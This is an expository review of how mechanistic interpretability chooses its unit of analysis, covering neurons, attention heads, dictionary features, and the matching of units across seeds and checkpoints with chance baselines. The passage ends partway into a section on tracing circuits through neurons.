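# Choosing the Unit of Analysis in Mechanistic Interpretability: Neurons, Components, Features and Low-Dimensional Trajectories

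## The parts of a transformer that an explanation can name

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers record the numbers inside a trained model while it processes an input, change some of them, and work out which parts of the model do what. Their explanations have to name parts, such as a neuron that responds to French text, an attention head that copies a name, or a direction that represents refusal. The kind of part that an explanation names and follows is its unit of analysis. A language model has several kinds of parts, which differ enormously in size.

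Researchers had little need to choose a unit of analysis in early neural networks, because they could inspect the whole network. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2026) traces this practice to 1986, when Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published the backpropagation algorithm and checked what their network had learned by inspecting every activation and weight. Even a model with a hundred million weights, tiny by present standards, is too large for anyone to read this way.

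### One token through one layer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). Pythia-160m is a convenient example. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released it in *Pythia* as one of 16 models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, along with 154 checkpoints of each model (copies of the weights saved at different points in training).

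In Pythia-160m, each token's vector has 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back.

Take the prompt "The capital of France is" and follow the last token, "is". The layer begins with attention, which in this model means 12 attention heads working in parallel. At every position $t$ a head computes three short vectors of 64 numbers: a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. It then compares the query at "is" with the key at each position so far and turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

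$$A_{t,t'} = \operatorname{softmax}_{t'}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the short vectors, 64. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds the product to the stream at "is". If a head puts most of its weight on "France", the stream at "is" now contains some information about France. Only attention heads move information between positions in this way.

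The MLP block comes next (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron), and it processes each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The first matrix expands the 768 numbers to 3,072. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ acts on each one separately, and the second matrix maps them back to 768. A neuron is one of the 3,072 coordinates, taken just after $\sigma$. The block multiplies a fixed column of $W_2$ by the neuron's value and adds the result to the stream.

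Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the whole layer as two additions, where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream that enters layer $\ell$:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Under these equations, the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything that heads and MLP blocks have written so far, so researchers can ask what a single head or block contributed. The equations omit layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each read. Pythia also differs from them by running the attention and MLP parts of each layer in parallel. Both read $h_{\ell-1}$, so an MLP block cannot use what the heads in its own layer write.

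Heads and MLP blocks together go by the name of components: the architecture itself draws their borders.

### Which axes mean something

A vector in a transformer might contain 768 or 3,072 numbers. Whether it makes sense to ask what each number stands for depends on what the network does to the vector next.

The MLP's hidden layer applies $\sigma$ to each coordinate separately. If $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, it turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). (Pythia uses GELU, a similar but smoother function.) Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The axes therefore matter to the computation, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, say that such a space has a privileged basis. They reserve the word "neuron" for axes of this kind, while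 Mueller and colleagues use it for any coordinate of a layer's vector.

The residual stream has no operation that acts on each coordinate separately. Every part of the network reads from it and writes to it through a matrix, so one could rotate the stream, build the opposite rotation into each reading matrix, and get a network with different coordinates but identical outputs. On this argument, coordinate 412 of the stream is no more likely to mean something than any other direction.

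In trained models, the coordinates of the residual stream are not quite interchangeable. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a 200-million-parameter model whose stream had 1,280 dimensions, and found 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer that reached extreme values. If features lay in random directions, their size would be spread over all the coordinates. They then trained models with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers' computations. These models performed as well as the original, and the extreme coordinates disappeared from the stream. They tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, which scales the step for each weight by that weight's own gradient history and so depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. A follow-up on a 12-million-parameter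 model, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation, since the effect vanished when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam. The special coordinates seem to be a by-product of training that the network does not need.

Adam's dependence on axes also affects attention heads, which matters when comparing two models. Biderman and colleagues trained Pythia with Adam, for example. A head's attention scores depend on its query and key matrices only through their product $W_Q^\top W_K$, which doesn't change when both matrices are rotated together. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained pairs of transformers that initially differed only by such rotations and so computed exactly the same function. The two models in each pair stayed indistinguishable under gradient descent, but under Adam they separated at the first step,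 and by the end of training their products differed by 56% in relative size.

### Why a neuron need not mean one thing

A privileged basis makes properties of the input more likely to line up with individual neurons, but does not guarantee it. Some neurons in vision models respond to only one thing, such as a curve in a certain orientation, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues consider such neurons rare in large language models. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. Mueller and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. A researcher who saw this neuron active would learn little about the input.

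The best-known explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Features represented by such directions interfere, because each active feature looks like a faint presence of others, but the interference is small if most features are absent most of the time.

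Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a small network to store five features, of unequal importance, in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a regular pentagon. In this arrangement, an active feature also produces a reading of about 0.31 times its strength on each neighbour and −0.81 times its strength on each of the two opposite features. ReLU removes the negative readings, but the positive ones remain as interference.

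How far this carries over to real models is unsettled, as the toy-model paper acknowledges. Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that a layer might have exactly as many features as dimensions, and its neurons would still respond to mixtures if the features did not align with individual neurons. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemanticity arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature. Under any of these explanations, a neuron does not reliably represent a single meaning, so the choice of a unit does not depend heavily on which one is correct.

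*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) looks for units other than neurons because a single neuron often appears to activate in several unrelated contexts. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called its dictionary. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

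### Features, circuits and interventions

In most of this work, a feature is a direction in activation space that represents one property of the input or output. For example, Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that can be used to push a model towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues caution that such a direction may be only one of several ways in which the model represents refusal.

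The definition of a feature is less settled than the term's use in practice. Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three candidates. The first, that a feature is any function of the input, admits arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, that a feature is a property people understand, excludes properties that a network may have learned but people don't understand. They leaned towards the third, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would *reliably* dedicate a neuron, though they call this definition slightly circular. It also makes recurrence across networks part of the definition, so a property that appeared in only one network would hardly qualify.

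A circuit is a small subgraph of the network, made of components or features and their connections, that suffices to produce some behaviour. The standard example is the induction circuit. One head records at each token which token came before it, and a second head uses that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

To show that a unit does something, and does not merely accompany it, researchers intervene. Ablation removes the unit's information by fixing its activation at zero or at its average: set one head's output to zero on "The capital of France is", and see how far the probability of "Paris" falls. Activation patching puts in the value that the unit takes on another input: run the same prompt with the head's output from "The capital of Italy is", and see whether "Rome" gains on "Paris". Mueller and colleagues write both as one quantity,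 the indirect effect of a unit $V$ on some measure $m$ of the output:

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(V = v \mid x) - m(\mathrm{do}(V = v') \mid x)$$

Here $v$ is the unit's natural value on input $x$, and $v'$ is the value the experimenter imposes. The choice of $v'$ changes which units look important, so an ablation score and a patching score for the same head can differ. Interchange interventions use the same kind of swap to test a complete hypothesis about what information a part of the network carries.

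### Counting the units

Pythia-160m has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP block of 3,072 hidden coordinates, according to Hugging Face's copy of its configuration file (*pythia-160m / config.json*). The weight counts below are calculated from the model's widths and ignore the small bias terms.

| Unit | Number in Pythia-160m | Weights in each | On the architecture's axes? | How to search |
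|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP block | 12 | about 4.7 million | yes | test every one |
| Attention head | 144 | about 197,000 | yes | test every one |
| Neuron | 36,864 | about 1,500 | yes | test every one, at greater cost |
| Dictionary feature | as many as the researcher chooses | none: the dictionary is a separate network | no | train a dictionary |

A dictionary may have tens of thousands of features for each layer. With 32 features per dimension of the residual stream, a dictionary for one layer of Pythia-160m would have 24,576 features, and dictionaries for all twelve layers would have nearly 295,000. The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of units. The model has 10,296 pairs of attention heads, which a researcher could test exhaustively given enough time, and about 679 million pairs of neurons.

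Mueller and colleagues compare units on much the same properties: how fine-grained they are, whether one can enumerate them, and whether they align with the architecture's axes. Blocks and layers are few and easy to search, but each does so much that knowing it matters explains little. Neurons are fine-grained and can still be enumerated, but they are polysemantic. Heads are easier to list than neurons, but most of them also do several jobs. Directions that don't align with the axes can be both fine-grained and intelligible, but there are infinitely many of them. Researchers have to find them by optimisation, which may pick out structure that the original model does not use.

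These comparisons assume that a good explanation should be sparse (use little of the network), general (hold over a wide range of inputs), selective (cover the phenomenon and little else) and faithful to what the original model does. If the aim is to explain a behaviour to people, they must also be able to understand the explanation. Mueller and colleagues think features are usually easier to understand than neurons, though they doubt that anyone can yet measure this reliably. Explanations that use finer units tend to be sparse and selective, while those that use coarser units tend to be general. The best unit therefore depends on the purpose. A whole layer may be good enough for someone who only wants to know where to edit a model.

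These criteria do not include recurrence, although Mueller and colleagues do list sensitivity to the training set-up and to random variation as a weakness of learned directions. A researcher can meet all the criteria on a single frozen set of weights. But developers may train the model for another ten thousand steps, retrain it from a different random seed, or fine-tune it for a new task. An explanation that named neuron 1,207 of layer 5, one head, or entry 9,000 of a dictionary then either carries over or has to be redone from scratch. Which of these units can a researcher find again when the model changes?

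## What it means to track a unit reliably

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, discuss the claim that "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" (such as "Mary" in "John gave a drink to Mary"). If the neurons that take part in this job keep changing, they argue, the claim captures an implementation detail and sits at the wrong level of description. A scientific theory should describe mechanisms at a level of abstraction that is invariant. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) takes a similar position: if explanations are to generalise across seeds, checkpoints and architectures, they should rest on quantities that do not depend on the implementation. (A seed is the random number that fixes a model's initial weights and the order of its training data.)

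The argument depends on the empirical claim that the parts doing a job change while the mechanism stays the same. Biderman and colleagues cite Tigges and colleagues (2024), who compared circuits across checkpoints and model sizes, and describe the parts that changed as neurons. But Barez and colleagues and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describe the same result as a change of components. The other evidence in the passage, from Rivière and Trott (2025), is also about attention heads. They found that the layers containing the heads most responsible for telling word senses apart varied between seeds. This evidence counts against naming a particular head at least as much as against naming neuron 347, and the case against neurons needs measurements of neurons.

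The argument also assumes that an explanation should cover more than one set of weights. Whether it should depends on what the explanation is for. Someone explaining why one deployed model gave one answer can correctly name neuron 347. Biderman and colleagues accept that such explanations are useful, for example in product assurance, but consider them fundamentally limited as science. They also point out that anyone who studies a phenomenon across seeds has already decided to treat the details specific to each seed as noise, and they want researchers to make that decision deliberately.

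Finally, tracking a unit reliably requires an invariant level of description, which may not exist. Biderman and colleagues concede that in a variety of settings even high-level mechanisms vary widely between models, and that this changes how the models behave in edge cases. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* therefore treats the right level as something to discover. A researcher describes a mechanism, tests which parts of the description still hold when conditions change, and then keeps the original level, moves to a more abstract one, or concludes that several levels each capture part of the mechanism. This approach seems more defensible because it doesn't assume that coarser units are more stable.

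### Same slot or same job

"The same neuron" can mean the same slot in the weight matrices, which is identity by index. Researchers who track by index check whether that slot's job changes. The phrase can also mean whichever unit does the same job, as scored by some functional test. This is identity by role, and tracking by it means finding which slot does the job now.

Which kind of identity is in doubt depends on what changes between the two observations:

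| What changes | Does the index of a neuron or head carry over? | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| The input | yes | Does the unit do the same job on other text? |
| The checkpoint, within one run | yes | Has the job moved to another unit? |
| The seed | no | Which unit, if any, is the counterpart? |
| The model, through fine-tuning | yes | Has fine-tuning moved or altered the job? |
| The model, to another size | no, and the number of units differs | Which unit or group of units is the counterpart? |

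Even the units that are easiest to track, which occupy the same slot on every input, can appear to do different jobs on different texts. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) on BERT, an early language model, in which single neurons and directions seemed to encode simple concepts partly because the researchers had looked at a narrow set of texts.

Learned features are harder to follow than the table suggests because they have no fixed position in the model. Barez and colleagues note that a feature found at one checkpoint has no automatic counterpart at another, and that a sparse autoencoder trained at one checkpoint performs worse when applied to another. If a researcher trains a new dictionary at each checkpoint, entry 9,000 in one does not correspond to entry 9,000 in the next.

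### Why an index means nothing in another run

The neurons of an MLP block have no natural order. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ treats every coordinate alike, so reordering before it or after it gives the same result, and

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) = (W_2 P^\top)\,\sigma(P W_1 h + P b_1)$$

The right-hand side computes exactly the same function with a different set of weights, obtained by reordering the rows of $W_1$ and the entries of $b_1$, then reordering the columns of $W_2$ to match. Each MLP block in Pythia-160m has 3,072 neurons, so it has 3,072!, or roughly $10^{9381}$, equivalent orderings. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives a count of about $10^{55109}$ for ResNet50, an image classifier. Only the random seed determines which ordering a training run ends up with.

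Attention heads can also be reordered without changing the model's output, though in fewer ways than neurons. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so 12 heads can be arranged in 12! (about 479 million) equivalent orders. Layers run one after another and cannot be swapped this way. A researcher studying another training run of the same architecture can therefore learn something from the label "layer 8" but nothing from "neuron 347".

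Within a single run, a neuron's index persists because training updates each weight in place, but two neurons could gradually exchange functions. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) provide indirect evidence that this is uncommon in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*. They trained two small image classifiers from different seeds, found the permutation that best aligned the finished networks, and applied the same permutation to earlier checkpoints. They measured the fit by the barrier, which is how much worse a network performs on the straight line between two sets of weights than at its ends. Without reordering, the barrier in classification error between the finished networks was around 70%. With the permutation from the end of training, it was between 3% and 8% at every point in training. If neurons had often exchanged functions, that permutation should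 have fitted the earlier checkpoints badly. However, the barrier is a property of whole networks, so a few neurons could have changed functions without being detected, and the result may not carry over to language models.

*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that networks trained from different seeds differ only in the order of their neurons. Kwok and colleagues made two copies of a small image classifier with identical initial weights, changed one copy slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce solutions with a large barrier between them, and reordering the neurons did not lower it. They conclude that the copies probably differ in what they compute, although a better matching algorithm might still have aligned them. The same change had a much smaller effect when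 made 0.5% of the way through training.

Fine-tuning starts from weights that have already settled, and Kwok and colleagues found that pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than freshly initialised ones. Keeping the old indices after fine-tuning is therefore a sensible starting point, but it isn't guaranteed to work, particularly in language models. When they fine-tuned BERT models on two language-inference tasks, the checkpoint with the most pre-training had the largest barriers.

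### Finding the counterpart

To match neurons between two models trained from different random seeds, researchers usually run both models on the same text and record each neuron's activation at every token. They then correlate every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other. Correlation ignores scale, so a neuron that fires twice as strongly in the second model can still match perfectly.

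Suppose that each of two models has three neurons, and that the text has four tokens: "12", "bonjour", "Alice" and "the". In run A, neuron 1 fires only on "12", neuron 2 only on "bonjour" and neuron 3 only on "Alice". In run B the same three neurons exist in another order. The correlations are:

| | B1 ("bonjour") | B2 ("Alice") | B3 ("12") |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 ("12") | −0.33 | −0.33 | 1 |
| A2 ("bonjour") | 1 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
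| A3 ("Alice") | −0.33 | 1 | −0.33 |

The diagonal compares neurons with the same index in A and B, and all three correlations there are −0.33. If we instead match each neuron in A to the neuron in B with the highest correlation, all three matches have a correlation of 1.

Best match can pair several neurons with the same partner, whereas one-to-one assignment uses every neuron exactly once and maximizes the total correlation. The Hungarian algorithm finds such an assignment exactly and in reasonable time. Both methods give the same answer in the example above, but they differ for a run C in which neuron 1 fires equally on "12" and "Alice", neuron 2 fires on "bonjour" and neuron 3 fires on "the". Best match pairs both A1 and A3 with C1, each with a correlation of 0.58, and the average over all three neurons is 0.72. One-to-one assignment must pair either A1 or A3 with C3, with a correlation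 of −0.33, and the average falls to 0.41 whichever of the two is paired with C3.

Real networks show the same pattern. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers from different seeds and matched the units of two of them in both ways. The methods agreed for most units. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that this happens because the networks use different numbers of units to represent the same subspace. If one network uses six units to represent faces and the other uses five, the sixth must be paired with an almost unrelated unit. Some units had no good partner under either method. In the first layer, best-match correlations ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3.

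One could also compare weights, for example by taking the cosine between the rows of $W_1$ that feed two neurons. This requires no data, but the two rows must lie in the same space. Rows from transformers trained with different seeds don't, because they read from the residual stream, whose coordinates are close to arbitrary. Cosines make more sense between neighbouring checkpoints, or between two dictionaries trained on the same activations. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) avoids the problem for attention heads by comparing their attention scores, which relate tokens to tokens and so mean the same thing in every model.

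Matching by weights is also harder to compute. Ainsworth and colleagues show that matching by activations splits into a separate assignment problem for each layer, while matching by weights ties the layers together, since reordering one layer's neurons reorders the next layer's inputs. Finding the best match by weights is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers, so they improve one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, which can miss a match that exists. Sharma and colleagues found that weight matching failed on checkpoints from before about epoch 80, even though the permutation from the end of training aligned those checkpoints well.

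Comparing two circuits means comparing two sets of units. The usual measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 20 heads that share 10 score 10/30, or 0.33. Computing the overlap requires first deciding which units count as the same, and interpreting it requires knowing what varied between the two sets. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 across 40 seeds on 100 classes of images, but these were seeds of the procedure that searches for circuits. The result shows that the search is repeatable, but not whether a retrained network would contain the same circuit.

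### What chance alone produces

Two random unit vectors in 768 dimensions have a cosine of zero on average, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.036. A cosine of 0.14 between two particular vectors would therefore be a striking result. But matching procedures don't look at two particular vectors. They search through thousands of candidates and keep the best one. With $M$ random candidates in $d$ dimensions, the average best cosine is at most about

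$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{d}}$$

For 16,384 candidates in 768 dimensions, this ceiling is 0.16 and the typical best match is about 0.14. The mean max cosine similarity, a common score for comparing dictionaries, is the average of these best matches over a whole dictionary, so two dictionaries of pure noise would score about 0.14.

The true chance level is usually higher because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If the vectors effectively occupied only 50 of the 768 dimensions, the best of 16,384 unrelated candidates would reach about 0.5. The chance level for set overlap depends on the size of the unit. Two random sets of 20 heads from Pythia-160m's 144 have a Jaccard overlap of around 0.07, while two random sets of 100 neurons from its 36,864 have an overlap of around 0.001. The same overlap is therefore much better evidence of a real match for neurons than for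 heads.

No formula gives the similarity that chance alone would produce between real activations, so researchers have to estimate it from data. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, do this by shuffling. They record both networks on the same inputs, shuffle the order of the inputs in one recording so that the two no longer match, recompute the similarity, and repeat this many times. If the reported number is the best score over many pairs of layers, they also take the best score over many pairs in each shuffled copy, so that the null (the distribution of scores under chance) reflects how much searching raises the score. Earlier work had reported that networks come to represent data more similarly as they get larger. After this correction, most of that trend disappeared for measures of overall similarity, although networks still agreed on which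 inputs are near neighbours.

Shuffling tests only whether two units are related at all, and neurons run on the same text can easily pass that test. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) uses a stricter null. It computes a neuron's excess correlation, which is its best correlation with any neuron in another seed minus its best correlation with any coordinate of the same layer after a random rotation. The rotation preserves what the layer represents but destroys its privileged basis, so excess correlation measures how much better real neurons match than arbitrary directions in the same space. In one GPT2-medium model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had an average excess correlation above 0.5.

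That count depends on a cutoff, and according to the same paper there is no principled way to choose one. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied a similar score to five GPT-2 Small models after 300,000 training steps. Raising the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the share of neurons counted as universal from 11.3% to 2.4%. Comparing such percentages between models of different sizes is also risky, because the chance term may grow faster with model size than the real matches do (*From Plato to Aristotle*, 2026). A larger model would then seem to have a smaller share of universal neurons even if its neurons matched just as well.

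### Small errors over many steps

Even a good matching procedure makes mistakes, and they accumulate over a long chain. Suppose a researcher trains a new dictionary at every checkpoint and matches each one to the next, with 99% of matches correct. If the errors are independent and never cancel, the share of features still on the right track after $n$ steps is $0.99^n$. That is 82% after 20 steps and 21% after the 153 steps between Pythia's 154 checkpoints. To keep 90% of features on the right track through all 153 steps, the researcher would need about 99.93% of matches to be correct at each step.

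The problem is worse for explanations that name several units. If each feature in a ten-feature circuit is matched with 99% accuracy at each step, all ten are still matched correctly 90% of the time after one step, but only 13% of the time after 20 steps.

Matching every checkpoint directly to a single reference avoids the chain, but the two things being matched are then further apart. Sharma and colleagues aligned two image classifiers, A and B, separately to a third network, C, and then measured the barrier between A and B. It was much higher than when they aligned A to B directly, although it shrank as the networks got wider. So two matches that each look good may not combine into a good third one. Neurons and heads followed by index within one run need no matching, which is an advantage over learned features.

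### Stability and importance

The main objection to choosing units by how well they can be tracked is that a quantity can be stable because it is trivial. Every language model trained on English will have some direction that separates common words from rare ones, and we learn little about how the model does anything interesting by finding that direction again in a new seed. Biderman and colleagues themselves cite a stronger example, the finding by Heap and colleagues (2025) that sparse autoencoders give plausible-looking features even on networks with random, untrained weights. Such features could recur in every seed because they reflect the text rather than anything the model learned in training.

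A method can also produce stability by design. *Certified Circuits* achieves high overlap partly because it includes a component only when that component is selected often enough across random variations of the data, and abstains otherwise. That may well be the right policy, but some of the unstable components it leaves out could matter.

Units that vary between models may be the ones to study when the aim is to predict what a particular model will do in an unusual situation. Biderman and colleagues describe work in which Li and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models and found that particular attention patterns were associated with particular behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. These patterns differed between models, so a researcher who kept only what all the models shared would have discarded what explained the differences in behaviour.

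*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits a model's weights into simpler parts, questions whether there is a single correct set of parts to recover. Networks may be so redundant that many different decompositions describe the mechanism equally faithfully, in which case two runs of the method could produce different results that are both correct. The paper still treats consistency across seeds as desirable, but faithfulness to the mechanism as closer to the real goal.

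Stability and importance sometimes go together. When Nandan and colleagues set the universal neurons of GPT-2 Small to zero, the model's predictions changed substantially, and they report that removing *all* the other neurons had very little effect. The second result is hard to take at face value, since it would mean that the model barely uses about 94% of its MLP neurons. The damage from removing the universal neurons was also concentrated in the first layer. Stability can suggest which units to test, but it can't replace a causal test of each one.

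If an explanation is supposed to hold beyond one set of weights, researchers must therefore be able to find its units again in other models more reliably than chance, and those units must cause the behaviour. They can check both at once by repeating the intervention on the matching unit in the other model. If neuron 347 in one training run matches neuron 1,902 in another, removing either one should impair its model's handling of indirect objects.

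## Single neurons: exact and cheap, but hard to identify again

Single neurons require almost no setup to study. The network already computes their values, so the values are exact and require no extra training. However, it is hard to recognise the same neuron in another training run, and sometimes hard to work out what it does in the current one. For these reasons, work published up to 2024 mostly counted against using neurons as the unit of analysis. A 2026 study of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, made a much stronger case for them, at least for explaining one fixed model.

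### How many neurons recur in another run

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds, at two sizes. It measured correlations between neurons over 100 million tokens of varied text and called a neuron universal if its excess correlation (its best match minus the rotated baseline) averaged more than 0.5 across the other four models. Only 4.16% of neurons in GPT-2 Small passed, and just over 1% in GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-160m.

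The models shared an architecture and training data, so the comparison was about as favourable to neurons as the researchers could make it. In GPT-2 Medium, a neuron's best correlation in the most similar of the four models was on average only 0.049 higher than in the least similar. This gap is too small for one unusual model to have skewed the average, and it means that a neuron without a good counterpart in one model usually lacks one in the others too.

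The universal neurons are inactive on most tokens and fire strongly on a few, and most have a clear interpretation. The most common type fires on a particular word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, GPT-2 Medium has a universal neuron that responds to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Other neurons respond to the previous token (one fires if it contains a comma), to the position in the text, to grammatical features such as plurals, or to topics such as places in Canada.

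Neurons later in the network are easier to describe by their effect on the output. One neuron raises the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. Others suppress a set of tokens and tend to fire when the next token is in that set. The researchers think that several promoting and suppressing neurons together produce a better calibrated prediction than one neuron could.

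Neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium has large output weights, but they point in directions that barely affect which token the model predicts. When the neuron fires, it lengthens the residual vector, and the final layer normalisation scales the whole vector back down, including the part that determines the prediction. The tokens keep roughly the same ranking, but the differences between their scores shrink. When the researchers forced the neuron to higher values, predictions became less certain overall, although in some cases they became more certain.

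These roles recur more reliably than individual neurons do. In all five GPT-2 Medium models, promoting neurons become more common from about halfway through the network, and suppressing neurons abruptly take over near the end. The mix of roles at each depth is nearly the same in every run, even though only about one neuron in 80 has a close counterpart, so matching only individual neurons would miss most of this regularity.

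Even a universal neuron can be hard to identify in another run, because it may have several near-duplicates. The researchers found 105 neurons in GPT-2 Medium that respond to the marker at the start of a text. Their weights suggest that few are exact copies, and some may differ on rarer inputs. If several neurons in the other run match almost equally well, small differences in the test text could determine which one looks like the counterpart.

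### Neurons that are easy to name but that the network hardly needs

Research on image classifiers had earlier raised a different worry, which is that a neuron's obvious meaning may have little to do with how the finished network works. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, studied neurons that respond mainly to one class of image. (In these networks a "neuron" is a channel, the whole map of activations that one filter produces.) They scored each neuron with a selectivity index:

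$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation on the class where that average is highest, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average activation on all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and one that responds only to dogs scores 1.

Most earlier studies had tested such neurons by ablating them after training. Leavitt and Morcos objected that ablation can miss an important property if several neurons share it, and that it cannot show whether the network needed to learn the property. They instead added a penalty on selectivity to the training loss. In ResNet20, a small image classifier, they cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around 2%. In a larger classifier, ResNet18, reducing selectivity raised accuracy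 by more than 2%. They also checked whether the network had moved its selectivity into directions that combine several neurons, and found that selectivity had fallen there too.

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied why networks learn selective neurons if they don't need them. They tracked selectivity over 90 epochs (passes through the training data) in ResNet-50, another image classifier. In the early and intermediate layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch, fell quickly over the next few and then levelled off. Penalising selectivity in these layers from the start of training clearly reduced the network's final accuracy, but applying the same penalty from the end of the first epoch onwards barely reduced it. They conclude that the selective neurons in these layers remain from a brief period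 in which the network depended on them.

Their ablations partly support this account. Removing the most selective neurons hurt performance more in early epochs than in later ones, but in the early and intermediate layers it always hurt less than removing random neurons. In the last group of layers, selective neurons remained important throughout training, as one would expect so close to the output.

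These results are a reason not to assume that a neuron with a clear label matters. They are weaker evidence about tracking individual neurons, because the selectivity curves average over whole groups of layers. A falling average could mean that the same neurons became less selective, or that some lost their selectivity while others gained a little. Ranadive and colleagues also caution that the findings may not carry over to language models.

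### One neuron with several apparent meanings

A neuron's label can be wrong even when the model hasn't changed. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at which sentences from each of four text collections most strongly activated a given neuron. On Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, while those from novels described people taking out or handing over an object.

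To see how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how each set was chosen. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets containing the sentences that most activated a neuron, against 14% of random sets. But the patterns changed with the source of the text, and a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of the model's activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within each region. The ten sentences that lie furthest in *any* direction therefore tend to resemble each other, whether or not the direction means anything. The researchers also measured how word frequencies change with a neuron's activation. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed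 a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections, but that is still far more than chance would produce, so some meanings hold across all the collections.

The "neurons" in this study are the 768 coordinates of BERT's final output for a sentence, which do not sit just after a nonlinearity as MLP neurons do. Random directions produced the illusion just as often, with patterns in 82% of sets, so the lesson applies to any unit that a researcher labels by its top examples, whether a neuron or a learned feature. To decide whether a unit at one checkpoint does the same job as a unit at another, researchers need to test both on text from varied sources.

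### Tracing a circuit through neurons

None of this rules out using neurons to explain what one model does. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons had looked worse than sparse autoencoder (SAE) features partly because earlier comparisons measured neurons in the wrong place and ranked them with a weak method.

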